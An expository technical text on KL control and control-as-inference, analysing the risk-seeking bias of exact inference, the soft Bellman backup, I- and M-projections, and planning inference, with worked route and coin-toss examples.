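Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, notes that the method, however it is derived, is optimal only for problems whose Bellman equation can be made linear. Patil judges that no attempt to remove this restriction has been satisfactory. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) reformulates KL control for systems defined in discrete time so that it needs no approximation of the dynamics.

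Engineers still use path-integral methods widely. In one variant, the controller simulates many trajectories, weights them by their exponentiated rewards, and replans at least several times a second. Patil describes a four-legged robot that does this 100 times a second, and calls the approach "inherently robust to uncertainties". That description suits noise that the motors can counteract. Frequent replanning can correct a poor forecast, but not reverse a fall that has already happened.

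### Converting an ordinary MDP

An ordinary MDP rarely satisfies these conditions, but a planner can embed it in an LMDP, as Todorov did with the wearing machine. Ringstrom and Schrater (2019), in *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, describe the LMDP as a relaxation of the original problem. In each state, the passive dynamics $p$ and the state reward $r$ must satisfy

$$R(s,a)=r(s)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s)\big)$$

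Each action gives one such equation, which is linear in $r(s)$ and the logarithms of $p$. If the equations have a solution, the conversion preserves every original action exactly, but it also gives the controller options that no real action offers.

Suppose a gambler can play a game in two ways, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. Both are free, losing costs 3, and $\lambda=1$. The conversion makes $p$ a fair coin and adds a state reward of 0.02, which exactly cancels the KL penalty for either way of playing, so both keep their original costs in the LMDP. But the LMDP's controller can choose any probability of winning. It plans to win 95% of the time at a total cost of 0.62, whereas the real gambler can do no better than 1.2.

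If the gambler then plays in whichever real way is closest to the plan, it correctly chooses the one that wins 60% of the time. The error does harm earlier, when the gambler decides whether to play at all. A gambler who can avoid the game by accepting a sure loss of 1 should do so, but a planner that expects to lose only 0.62 in the game will play.

Rawlik and colleagues explain why matching the plan one step at a time does not solve this problem. The nearest real transition is the best choice only if the planner has valued the later states correctly, but those values assume that the agent can match the plan exactly from then on. Rawlik and colleagues instead propose choosing the real policy whose distribution over whole trajectories has the smallest KL divergence from the plan. This accounts for what the agent can do later, but it loses the closed-form solution that made KL control attractive.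 They add that the conversion replaces a short list of actions with a continuous choice, and that it does not apply to problems with continuous states or actions.

### The premium on a gamble

For a gamble with random reward $X$ that the agent cannot influence, the exponential backup gives the certainty equivalent, the sure reward that the planner values exactly as much:

$$\mathrm{CE}(X)=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(X/\lambda)\big]$$

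If the rewards vary little compared with $\lambda$, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{CE}(X)\approx\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2\lambda}$$

The planner adds a premium for variance. At $\lambda=4$ it would give up 0.125 units of expected reward for each additional unit of variance. Van den Broek and colleagues derive the equivalent result for costs. (Dvijotham and Todorov give the same expansion without the factor of one half.)

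An even chance of winning or losing 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its certainty equivalent depends on the temperature:

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Mean plus variance/(2λ) | Exact certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.434 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.827 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.993 |

At high temperatures the value approaches the mean, and at low temperatures it approaches the best possible outcome. Ortega and Braun give both limits for gambles in general. The approximation fails at low temperatures. At $\lambda=0.25$, it gives the toss a value of twice the largest possible payoff.

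Raising the temperature might seem an easy cure, but the same $\lambda$ also determines how far the agent departs from its default policy. In the two-route example, exact inference favours the risky route with odds of

$$8\,\big(1+e^{-2/\lambda}\big)\ \text{to}\ 1$$

These odds approach 8 to 1 as the temperature falls and 16 to 1 as it rises, so no temperature makes the planner prefer the safe route. At a high temperature, the planner values the coin toss correctly but stays close to the default policy, which is 16 times as likely to complete the shorter route's moves as the safe route's.

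Variance is also an incomplete measure of the bias. Consider two gambles at $\lambda=1$:

- A lottery ticket pays 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing.
- An insurer's bet pays 0.2 with probability 99% and otherwise loses 9.8.

The lottery ticket and the insurer's bet both have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, but KL control values the ticket at 5.40 and the bet at 0.19. The overvaluation is far larger when the rare outcome is good. In the insurer's bet, the planner underestimates the rare loss, treating a 1% chance of losing 10 units as a loss of 0.01 when the expected loss is 0.1.

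A premium that is the same for every option does not affect the choice between them. Suppose that each action earns a fixed reward plus a random amount from the same distribution. The premium then adds the same constant to each action's value, so ranking by certainty equivalent gives the same order as ranking by expected reward. Something similar may explain why Todorov's noisy grid caused so little trouble, since every action there was equally likely to miss its intended square.

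### How much luck a shortcut can replace

If the agent either reaches a goal or fails, the temperature no longer matters, and a simple rule gives the risk that the planner will accept. Assume again that the default policy chooses among four moves with equal probability, and that any departure from the available routes counts as failure. A route with $n$ exact moves and a final chance of success $p$ has posterior weight $4^{-n}p$. A sure route with $k$ more moves has weight $4^{-(n+k)}$. The planner therefore prefers the shortcut when

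$$p>4^{-k}$$

A route that is two steps shorter is preferable to certain success whenever its own chance exceeds 1/16.

How often the agent fails depends on how it uses the plan. If it always takes the more probable route, it can fail almost 15 times in 16 on a problem that it could solve every time. If it picks a route at random with the plan's probabilities, the worst case is a shortcut that succeeds about 20% of the time. The agent takes that shortcut about 75% of the time and reaches the goal in 39% of all attempts.

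With $m$ equally likely moves, the threshold is $m^{-k}$, so it depends on how the designer describes the problem. Adding six useless moves to an original four lowers the threshold for a two-step shortcut from 1/16 to 1/100. The planner will then accept much worse odds, even though neither route has changed.

Repeating the inference with each posterior policy as the next default raises the threshold for the two-step shortcut to 1/4 after two rounds, 1/2 after four and 0.84 after sixteen. The planner takes fewer gambles as the rounds increase, but after any finite number it still prefers some risky shortcuts to certain success.

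### Why noise weakens the incentive to correct errors

The same bias can make an agent passive. Suppose that an agent will end up at a random position $x$, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and will pay a cost of $x^2$. The expected cost is the square of the mean plus the variance, or 5. KL control with $\lambda=4$ gives

$$-4\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-x^2/4)\big]=\frac{2^2}{1.5}+2\log1.5\approx3.48$$

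For any mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this risk-seeking cost is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{1+2\sigma^2/\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The first term affects how hard the agent steers. A risk-neutral planner counts the full $\mu^2$ as the cost of aiming off target, however strong the noise. The KL-control planner divides it by 1.5 here, and by more under stronger noise. Moving the mean to zero would reduce the expected cost by 4 but the risk-seeking cost by only 2.67, so the planner would not make this correction at a cost of 3, even though doing so would lower the total expected cost.

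The planner undervalues the correction because it assumes that noise will move the agent part of the way to the target. Its tilted distribution has a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67, which corresponds to noise moving the agent a third of the way on average. Stronger noise makes such a favorable move more likely. With a noise variance of 4 instead of 1, the planner counts only a third of $\mu^2$.

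Watson and Peters (2021), in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, describe the same effect in linear systems with several dimensions. If the matrix $\Lambda$ gives the quadratic cost of future errors and $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance, risk-seeking control replaces $\Lambda$ with

$$\Big(\Lambda^{-1}+\frac{2}{\lambda}\Sigma\Big)^{-1}$$

With $\Lambda=1$, $\Sigma=1$ and $\lambda=4$, this equals 2/3, the fraction in the example.

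A large valuation error may cause only a small loss. Suppose that shifting the mean by $c$ costs $c^2$. A risk-neutral planner shifts it by 1, for an expected total of 3, while the KL-control planner shifts it by 0.8, for a total of 3.08. The KL-control planner underestimates the cost of the original position by about 1.5, but its decision adds only 0.08 to the expected total. At a variance of 4, it shifts the mean by just 0.5, and the loss grows to 0.5, for a total of 6.5 instead of 6.

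Watson and Peters regard risk-seeking as an inherent problem of control as inference and include path-integral control among the affected methods. The results of van den Broek and colleagues qualify this claim. If the noise and the real cost of effort match at a temperature $\lambda_0$, a planner that uses $\lambda_0$ is risk-neutral. It becomes risk-seeking if it uses a lower temperature while the real cost of effort stays the same.

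For a system with unit noise, unit effort cost and a final cost of $x^2/2$, $\lambda_0$ is 1, and their formula for the control with time $\tau$ remaining becomes

$$u=-\frac{x}{1+\tau/\lambda}$$

Halving the temperature to 0.5 weakens the control by about 8% when $\tau=0.1$, but by almost half when $\tau=10$. The longer the agent has left, the more it relies on the noise to correct its position. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent stops steering because it assumes that the noise will follow the best possible path and effort would be wasted.

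### Reward scale and horizon

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves a risk-neutral plan unchanged, but in KL control with a fixed temperature $\lambda$, it has the same effect on the plan as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. At $\lambda=4$, the planner values a fair coin toss to win or lose 1 at 0.12, or 12% of the stake. It values the same toss for 10 at 7.25, or 73% of the stake, and for 100 at about 97. A single temperature can therefore make a planner nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small and almost indifferent to losing when they are large.

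A longer horizon adds much more bias when luck has lasting effects than when it tends to average out. Suppose an agent faces ten independent fair coin tosses that it cannot influence, winning or losing 1 on each. The exponentials multiply, so the certainty equivalents add up, giving a total of 1.24 at $\lambda=4$. Suppose instead that a single toss decides all ten rewards, perhaps because it determines which of two regions the agent will be stuck in for the next ten steps. The expected reward is still zero, but the certainty equivalent rises to 7.25.

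With a success-or-failure goal, only the difference in length between the routes affects the threshold. If each move is chosen from four equally likely ones, the planner accepts any total risk of failure below 3/4 to save one move. For example, it would choose a ten-step route with a 12% chance of failure at every step over an eleven-step route that never fails.

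## Does holding the transition model fixed remove the bias?

Holding the transition model fixed stops the planner from assuming that random transitions will turn out in its favor. The penalty on actions remains, and it can still make the planner take a risky route because it is shorter. Repeating the inference removes that effect too, but only if the planner measures its KL divergence from the posterior in the right direction.

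### Restricting the plan

Levine keeps the posterior over successful futures as the target and restricts the plans that may approximate it. Every candidate has the form

$$q_\pi(\tau)=\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The planner chooses the policy $\pi$, while the transitions and the initial state follow the true model. The target is

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac1Z\prod_t \pi_0(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,e^{R(s_t,a_t)/\lambda}$$

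Both products contain the same factors $P$, so these cancel in the KL divergence between them:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\pi\,\|\,p^*)=\lambda\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\Big]$$

Since $\lambda\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, the closest plan is the one that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

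This is the expected reward under the true model, minus $\lambda$ for each nat by which the policy departs from the default.

Levine identifies the procedure as structured variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the nearest member of a simpler family. Statisticians usually restrict the family to save computation and would prefer a closer fit. Here a perfect fit would be worse, because the agent could achieve it only by controlling the environment. The objective $J$ can never exceed $\lambda\log Z$, the value that exact inference assigns to the whole problem. In the two-route example, $\lambda\log Z$ is 0.16, while the best achievable $J$ is −0.32.

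### The soft Bellman backup

The planner finds the best policy by working backwards. If it already knows the values of the next states, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The policy should then maximise the average of $Q(s,a)-\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The algebra that solved the LMDP works again, this time over actions, and gives

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi^*(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$$

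Together these equations are the soft Bellman backup, called "soft" because $V$ is a smoothed maximum over actions that approaches the true maximum as the temperature falls. The exponential average now covers only the actions, which the agent controls. The next states are averaged in the ordinary way, whereas exact inference uses an exponential average for them too.

Writing the same backup in terms of desirability shows what has changed:

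$$z(s,a)=e^{R(s,a)/\lambda}\prod_{s'}z(s')^{P(s'|s,a)}$$

Exact inference averages the next states' desirabilities with an arithmetic mean, while the soft backup uses a geometric mean. For the coin toss, whose outcomes have desirabilities $e^4$ and $e^{-4}$, the arithmetic mean is 27.3. The geometric mean is 1, which corresponds to a reward of 0, the true average. Because the geometric mean raises desirabilities to powers, the soft backup equation is no longer linear.

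The new value of the toss reverses the choice of route:

| At $\lambda=0.25$ | Exact inference | Fixed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the coin toss | 0.83 | 0 |
| Forecast chance of a good toss | 0.9997 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the risky route | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| Weight of the safe route | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Odds of the risky route | 8 to 1 | 0.29 to 1 |

The agent now takes the safe route 77% of the time. The odds between the coin toss and an equally long route to a sure reward of 0 are now even, as they should be for a risk-neutral planner. Exact inference favoured the toss by 27 to 1.

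### The price of precise action

The planner still subtracts 0.35 for every exact move. At any temperature $\lambda$, the odds of the risky route are now $16\,e^{-1/\lambda}$ to 1. The factor of 16 comes from the two extra moves on the safe route.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Exact inference | Fixed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.36 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.29 |
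| 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.0007 |

Above a temperature of about 0.36, the planner with fixed transitions also prefers the risky route. Lowering the temperature removes this preference, but under exact inference it persists at every temperature.

The temperature that works depends on the rewards. Suppose the safe route earns only 0.5. It is still better than the gamble, which earns 0 on average, but at $\lambda=0.25$ the planner favours the gamble by 2.2 to 1, because the safe route's two extra moves incur a KL penalty of 0.69, more than the 0.5 they earn. The randomness of the coin toss doesn't cause this preference, since replacing the toss with a sure reward of 0 leaves the odds unchanged. The planner no longer overrates the toss or predicts it wrongly, but it still penalises the safe route as if exact moves were hard to make.

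Strictly, the planner is penalised for precise control, not for the length of its route. If the risky route ended with two more moves that had no effect, the planner would leave them to the default policy and incur no penalty for them. Rawlik and colleagues showed in 2010 that if the policy must be deterministic and the default is uniform, minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising ordinary expected cost. A deterministic policy departs from a uniform default by the same amount at every step, whichever actions it chooses, so the penalty is constant over a fixed number of steps. The problem is then as hard as the original Bellman equation, because the closed-form solution exists only if the policy may be random.

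### Causal entropy and soft actor-critic

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same backup from inverse optimal control. They wanted the most random policy that still matched an agent's observed behaviour, and they measured its randomness by the causal entropy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Each term measures the uncertainty in an action given only what the agent has seen so far. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes a second sum, $-\sum_t\log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, which measures the randomness of the environment. In the example, the coin toss adds 0.69 nats to the trajectory entropy and nothing to the causal entropy.

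Maximising causal entropy together with reward is nearly the same as KL control with fixed transitions and a uniform default. With $m$ moves available, the divergence from the uniform policy is $\log m$ minus the policy's entropy. If all plans have the same number of steps, the $\log m$ terms add up to a constant and don't affect the choice of plan. The two routes here differ in length, so the terms do matter. Omitting them removes the penalty on the longer route's extra moves, which lowers the odds of the risky route at $\lambda=0.25$ from 0.29 to 0.018.

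Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, implements the entropy version with two neural networks. The critic learns to estimate $Q$, and the actor learns a policy that maximises $Q(s,a)-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$.

Holding the transitions fixed makes it much easier to learn from experience. An agent that does not know $P$ can still observe where its actions lead, and the average of $R+V(s')$ over observed transitions is an unbiased estimate of the soft backup. The exponential backup takes the logarithm of an average, and Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, point out that samples give no unbiased estimate of such a quantity. A learner that applied the exponential backup to one observed next state at a time would accidentally lose the optimism, because $\lambda\log\exp(V/\lambda)$ is just $V$ for a single state, and averaging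 over many observations would give the ordinary mean.

### Two ways to measure the distance

So far the planner has minimised $\mathrm{KL}(q_\pi\|p^*)$, the divergence of its plan from the posterior. It could instead minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_\pi)$, still using the true transitions in $q_\pi$. Bhole and colleagues call the first the I-projection and the second the M-projection.

The reversal brings the bias back. The only part of $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_\pi)$ that depends on the policy is

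$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

To minimise it, the policy must give high probability to the actions that occur in successful futures. The best choice is exactly the policy obtained by conditioning on success, so the odds of taking the risky route are again 8 to 1. The transitions in $q_\pi$ are correct, but the planner averages over $p^*$, where the coin almost always lands well. *VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) likewise warns that this direction can reduce the influence of large negative rewards and encourage risk-seeking. Holding the transition model fixed therefore helps only if the planner also evaluates its plans under that model.

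### Repeating the inference

A planner can adopt its new policy as the default and solve the problem again. With the I-projection, this gradually removes the price of precise action. The objective in round $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\pi\,\|\,q_{\pi_k})$$

Keeping the old policy $\pi_k$ incurs no penalty, so its score under the objective equals its expected reward. The new policy scores at least as high even after its penalty, so its expected reward is at least as high as the old policy's. Bhole and colleagues describe each round as solving an easier substitute problem, whose objective equals the original objective at the current policy and never exceeds the original objective at any other policy.

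Steady improvement could still stop short of the best policy. Rawlik and colleagues could only conjecture in 2010 that it does not. Two years later, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, proved that the expected cost converges to its minimum if the first default gives every action some probability. Their bound also limits the loss. After $N$ rounds, the policy falls short of the best expected reward by at most

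$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\pi^*}\,\|\,q_{\pi_0})$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In the two-route example this guarantees a shortfall below 1.39 after one round and 0.69 after two. The actual shortfalls are 0.23 and 0.005.

Repeating the M-projection is equivalent to repeatedly conditioning on success, so it has the risk-seeking limit that Lefebvre identified. Rawlik and colleagues had already proved in 2012 that this limit is the policy with the highest certainty equivalent for its total reward.

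The original example does not reveal the difference between the limits, because the safe route's reward of 1 exceeds even the inflated value of the toss. A safe route that pays 0.5 separates them. Each round of exact conditioning multiplies the odds of the gamble by the ratio of the average exponentiated rewards, $27.3/e^2\approx3.7$. Each round of the I-projection multiplies them by $e^{(0-0.5)/0.25}\approx0.14$. The table gives the odds of the risky route at $\lambda=0.25$:

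| Round | Safe pays 1, exact | Safe pays 1, fixed | Safe pays 0.5, exact | Safe pays 0.5, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.29 | 59 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.005 | 219 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0001 | 808 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.000002 | 2,985 | 0.005 |

With the transition model fixed, one more round is enough for the planner to stop avoiding the extra moves. With exact conditioning, additional rounds put more and more probability on the worse route, so the plan gets worse.

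Exact conditioning can still work if the planner repeats it many times at a high temperature. Rawlik and colleagues note that the risk-seeking objective approaches the risk-neutral one as the temperature rises, so repeated Bayesian inference can give nearly optimal policies for any such problem. It takes many rounds because each one barely moves the plan away from the default. At $\lambda=4$, the certainty equivalent of the toss is 0.12, below the safe route's 0.5. Each round then multiplies the odds of the gamble by 0.91, and the planner needs 30 rounds to favour the safe route. The I-projection needs 23 rounds at the same temperature and only two at $\lambda=0.25$.

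For problems that never end, Rawlik and colleagues derived a version of the I-projection that updates the policy one step at a time. It resembles Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience, but it averages over the current policy's next actions instead of taking the best one. The numbers it learns for the best actions converge to their true values, and those for all other actions fall without limit. Other researchers had independently developed the same update and called it dynamic policy programming.

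### Changing the problem to suit exact inference

The I-projection gives up exact inference, together with the linear equations that made KL control attractive. Arriojas and colleagues keep both in their 2023 paper by changing the problem instead. Exact inference tilts the transitions towards good outcomes, so they give it a model that leans equally far towards bad ones:

$$p_b(s'|s,a)\;\propto\;P(s'|s,a)\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$$

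Conditioning on success multiplies these probabilities by $e^{V(s')/\lambda}$, which restores the true model. A correction to the reward is also necessary, because the pessimistic model makes every uncertain action look too bad. The planner adds

$$\delta(s,a)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,p_b(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

In the coin toss with $\lambda=0.25$, the altered model gives the good outcome a probability of 0.0003. The exponential backup then gives the toss a value of −0.83, which is as far below the true mean as the original value was above it. Adding the correction $\delta=0.83$ brings the value to 0, the true mean. Given success, the posterior probability of a good toss is exactly one half.

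In a longer problem, the values depend on the changes the planner is calculating, so they are not available in advance. Arriojas and colleagues first solve the unaltered problem by exact inference, then use the resulting values to adjust the transitions and rewards, and repeat. They stop when the posterior transitions match the true ones to within a KL divergence of $10^{-6}$ for every state and action.

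Their main test is a maze beside a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1 and each trap a reward of −5, and the agent returns to the start when it reaches the goal or a trap. In six states, a wind pushes the agent left with probability 0.35 and down with probability 0.35. The temperature is 0.02, which is low enough that exact inference assigns most gambles nearly the value of their best outcome. Without the correction, the agent fails to predict how often it will fall. With it, the agent predicts this accurately and finds the best policy.

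In a second maze, with scattered traps and winds of random strength and direction, the method found the same answer as value and policy iteration. The target transitions can differ from the original ones, so Arriojas and colleagues also simulated a breakdown in which the agent could no longer move up. The method's new policy used the wind to carry the agent where it could not walk. In a model-free version, the agent learned the corrections from a single set of data gathered by moving at random. Its first policy was too optimistic, but it reached the optimal policy in later rounds.

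All these tests used tables of states, with continuous benchmarks divided into cells. Arriojas and colleagues have no proof that the iteration always converges. The construction gives the same policy as the soft Bellman backup, including the tendency to avoid precise moves. Its advantage is that a planner can reuse software for exact inference, although the planner must run that software many times.

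### Do fixed transitions make policies too random?

Fellows and colleagues object that a planner that earns a bonus for entropy may never settle on the best policy. In their example, the agent first chooses between two actions. One earns a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and leads to a state with $k$ further actions, all equally worthless. Every transition is deterministic, so luck cannot affect the result. Without discounting, the probability of the worthless choice is

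$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\lambda}/k}$$

At $\lambda=0.25$ this exceeds one half once there are 55 worthless actions, and with 100 it is 65%. The agent gives up a guaranteed reward for the chance to act at random later. This example supports Fellows and colleagues' conclusion that the method is very sensitive to temperature. At $\lambda=1$ three worthless actions are enough to mislead the planner, while at $\lambda=0.1$ it takes about 22,000.

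Taking the most probable action does not help, because that action is wrong here. Forcing the policy to be deterministic from the start would help, but Fellows and colleagues observe that this makes the inference intractable, the same difficulty Rawlik and colleagues had encountered.

This example depends on rewarding entropy instead of penalizing KL divergence. If the default is uniform over the actions available in each state, choosing at random among 100 worthless actions incurs no penalty and earns no bonus, so the probability of the worthless choice at $\lambda=0.25$ drops from 65% to 2%. The objection still applies to KL control in another form, because a planner that penalizes precise action can also prefer a worse result, as it does when the safe route yields 0.5.

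Updating the default policy addresses both forms of the bias. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes methods that keep the default fixed, which converge to the best policy for the penalized objective, from methods that keep updating it, which converge to the policy that is optimal without the penalty. In the example with 100 worthless actions, a planner that adopted its misguided policy as the new default would choose a worthless action only 3% of the time in the next round.

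Fellows and colleagues adjust the temperature automatically, according to how badly the current value estimates violate the ordinary Bellman equation, which has no entropy bonus. An agent with poor estimates acts almost at random, and its policy becomes deterministic as the estimates improve. In their experiments, algorithms based on this idea matched soft actor-critic on simple control tasks and clearly outperformed it on complex ones.

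A fixed temperature can still work well in practice. Granados and colleagues acknowledge the objection but note that penalizing deterministic policies has been effective in some high-dimensional tasks. Fellows and colleagues accept that randomness helps an agent explore at first, but they object that a designer rarely knows enough about a complex problem to choose the right temperature, or the right schedule for lowering it, in advance.

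## Is planning a different kind of inference?

A planner can also drop the penalty on its policy. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing which kinds of randomness the inference problem counts. The resulting planner accounts correctly for the choices it will make later, but it still overestimates its chances of a lucky outcome unless the temperature is very high.

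### One energy, four entropies

Researchers who describe planning as inference solve several different problems. Marginal inference sums the weights of all trajectories and returns the full posterior. It is the same as KL control if the default policy is uniform. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which Attias used, finds the single trajectory with the greatest weight. Marginal MAP finds the action sequence with the greatest total weight, summed over all the state sequences that could occur.

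Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write each of these as a search for the distribution $q$ over trajectories that maximises

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log P(\tau)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+H_{\text{type}}(q)\Big)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the product of the true transition probabilities, with no policy in it, and their risk parameter is $1/\lambda$. The expectation, whose negative is the "energy", is the same for every type of inference, and only the entropy term changes. Entropy, $-\sum q\log q$, measures how random a distribution is, and the conditional entropy $H(x|y)$ is the average randomness left in $x$ once $y$ is known.

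| Type of inference | Randomness it counts | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Actions and transitions | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)$ |
| Planning | Transitions only | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Marginal MAP | Actions and transitions, minus the entropy of each action on its own | $H(s_1)+\sum_t\big[H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-H(a_t)\big]$ |
| MAP | None | $0$ |

The planning row is their own addition. Adding a uniform default policy to marginal inference lowers the value but leaves the plan unchanged.

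### Why planning ignores the randomness of actions

The planning entropy follows from letting the agent choose its policy freely. For any fixed policy $\pi$, marginal inference would maximise the sum of the usual expectation, the full entropy and $\sum_t\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi(a_t|s_t)]$, which appears because the policy is now part of the model. This last term is largest when $\pi(a_t|s_t) = q(a_t|s_t)$. It then equals $-\sum_t H(a_t|s_t)$ and cancels the actions' contribution to the full entropy.

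Suppose the risky route ends with two moves that change nothing, so both routes take four moves. Marginal inference counts 16 versions of the risky route, one for each pair of idle moves, but only one version of the safe route, so it ranks the risky route higher. Because of the cancellation, planning inference gives a route no extra weight for having more versions, so it compares the two routes on their outcomes.

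The planning objective must keep the entropy of the transitions. Added to the expected value of $\log P$, it gives the negative KL divergence between the planned and true transitions, which is zero when the plan uses the true ones. Without the entropy, the planner would penalize ordinary randomness. For example, at $\lambda=0.25$, MAP inference values a coin toss that gives a reward of 1 on either side at only 0.83, because any single trajectory includes only one of the two outcomes.

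### The theorem

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that planning inference finds the policy with the highest certainty equivalent for its total reward:

$$\lambda\log\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[e^{\sum_t R/\lambda}\Big]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t R\Big]-\lambda D(q)\Big\}$$

where $D(q)$ is the total divergence of the planned world from the real one:

$$D(q)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_1)\,\|\,P(s_1)\big)+\sum_t\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

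The best policy, $q^*(a_t|s_t)$, can be read directly from the solution. The problem is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

The soft Bellman backup penalises changes to the policy and forbids changes to the transitions. In planning inference, the policy can change without penalty, and the transitions can also change, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per nat.

In a backup, the planner therefore keeps the exponential average over next states but takes an ordinary maximum over actions, $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$. Planning inference directly produces the same risk-seeking policy that repeated conditioning on success approaches over many rounds.

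### How the types rank

At the optimum, the values that the different types assign to a problem have a fixed order:

$$\text{MAP},\ \text{marginal (uniform default)}\;\le\;\text{marginal MAP}\;\le\;\text{planning}\;\le\;\text{marginal}$$

The proof compares only the entropy terms, because the other terms are equal. When the dynamics are deterministic and the first state is known, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, so the choice between them matters only when the environment is random.

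Applied to the two routes at $\lambda=0.25$, with four moves each, the types give these results:

| Method | Value if safe pays 1 | Preferred route | Value if safe pays 0.5 | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.55 | Risky, 8 to 1 | 1.52 | Risky, 59 to 1 |
| Planning | 1 | Safe | 0.83 | Risky |
| Marginal MAP | 1 | Safe | 0.83 | Risky |
| MAP | 1 | Safe | 0.83 | Risky |
| Marginal, uniform default | 0.16 | Risky, 8 to 1 | 0.14 | Risky, 59 to 1 |
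| Maximum expected reward | 1 | Safe | 0.5 | Safe |

Planning inference corrects the original mistake: it compares a sure 1 with a toss it values at 0.83 and takes the safe route. If the safe route pays 0.5, however, the planner takes the toss, whose mean is 0. It also expects to win, with a probability of 0.9997. (Marginal MAP and MAP do equally well here only because nothing on either route requires the agent to adapt.)

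### The limit in which the bias disappears

As the temperature rises, any divergence from the true transitions becomes more expensive. In the limit of infinite $\lambda$ the planner has to set $q(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)=P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, and only the expected reward remains. The unknowns are then the probabilities $q(s_t,a_t)$ of being in each state and taking each action, and the problem is to maximise

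$$\sum_t\sum_{s_t,a_t}q(s_t,a_t)\,R(s_t,a_t)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a_{t+1}}q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})=\sum_{s_t,a_t}P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,q(s_t,a_t)$$

with the first state distributed as in the true model. The constraint requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability that flows into it from the step before. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in $q$, so this is a linear program, and a standard one: textbooks derive it for ordinary MDPs without any mention of inference.

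If the safe route has a reward of 0.5, planning inference selects it over the toss at any temperature above about 0.82, so the temperature does not have to reach the limit. Unlike KL control, planning inference has no policy penalty, so raising the temperature changes only how risk affects the plan.

A designer who wants some randomness in the policy can add it back separately. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give the policy an entropy bonus with a weight $\alpha$ between zero and $\lambda$, and show that the inference problem then counts a fraction $\alpha/\lambda$ of the action entropy. With $\alpha=0$ this is planning inference, and with $\alpha=\lambda$ it is marginal inference. If $\alpha$ stays fixed while $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the result is Levine's method with fixed transitions. Like the two weights of Bhole and colleagues, this lets the designer set the penalty for precise actions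 separately from the penalty for assuming lucky transitions.

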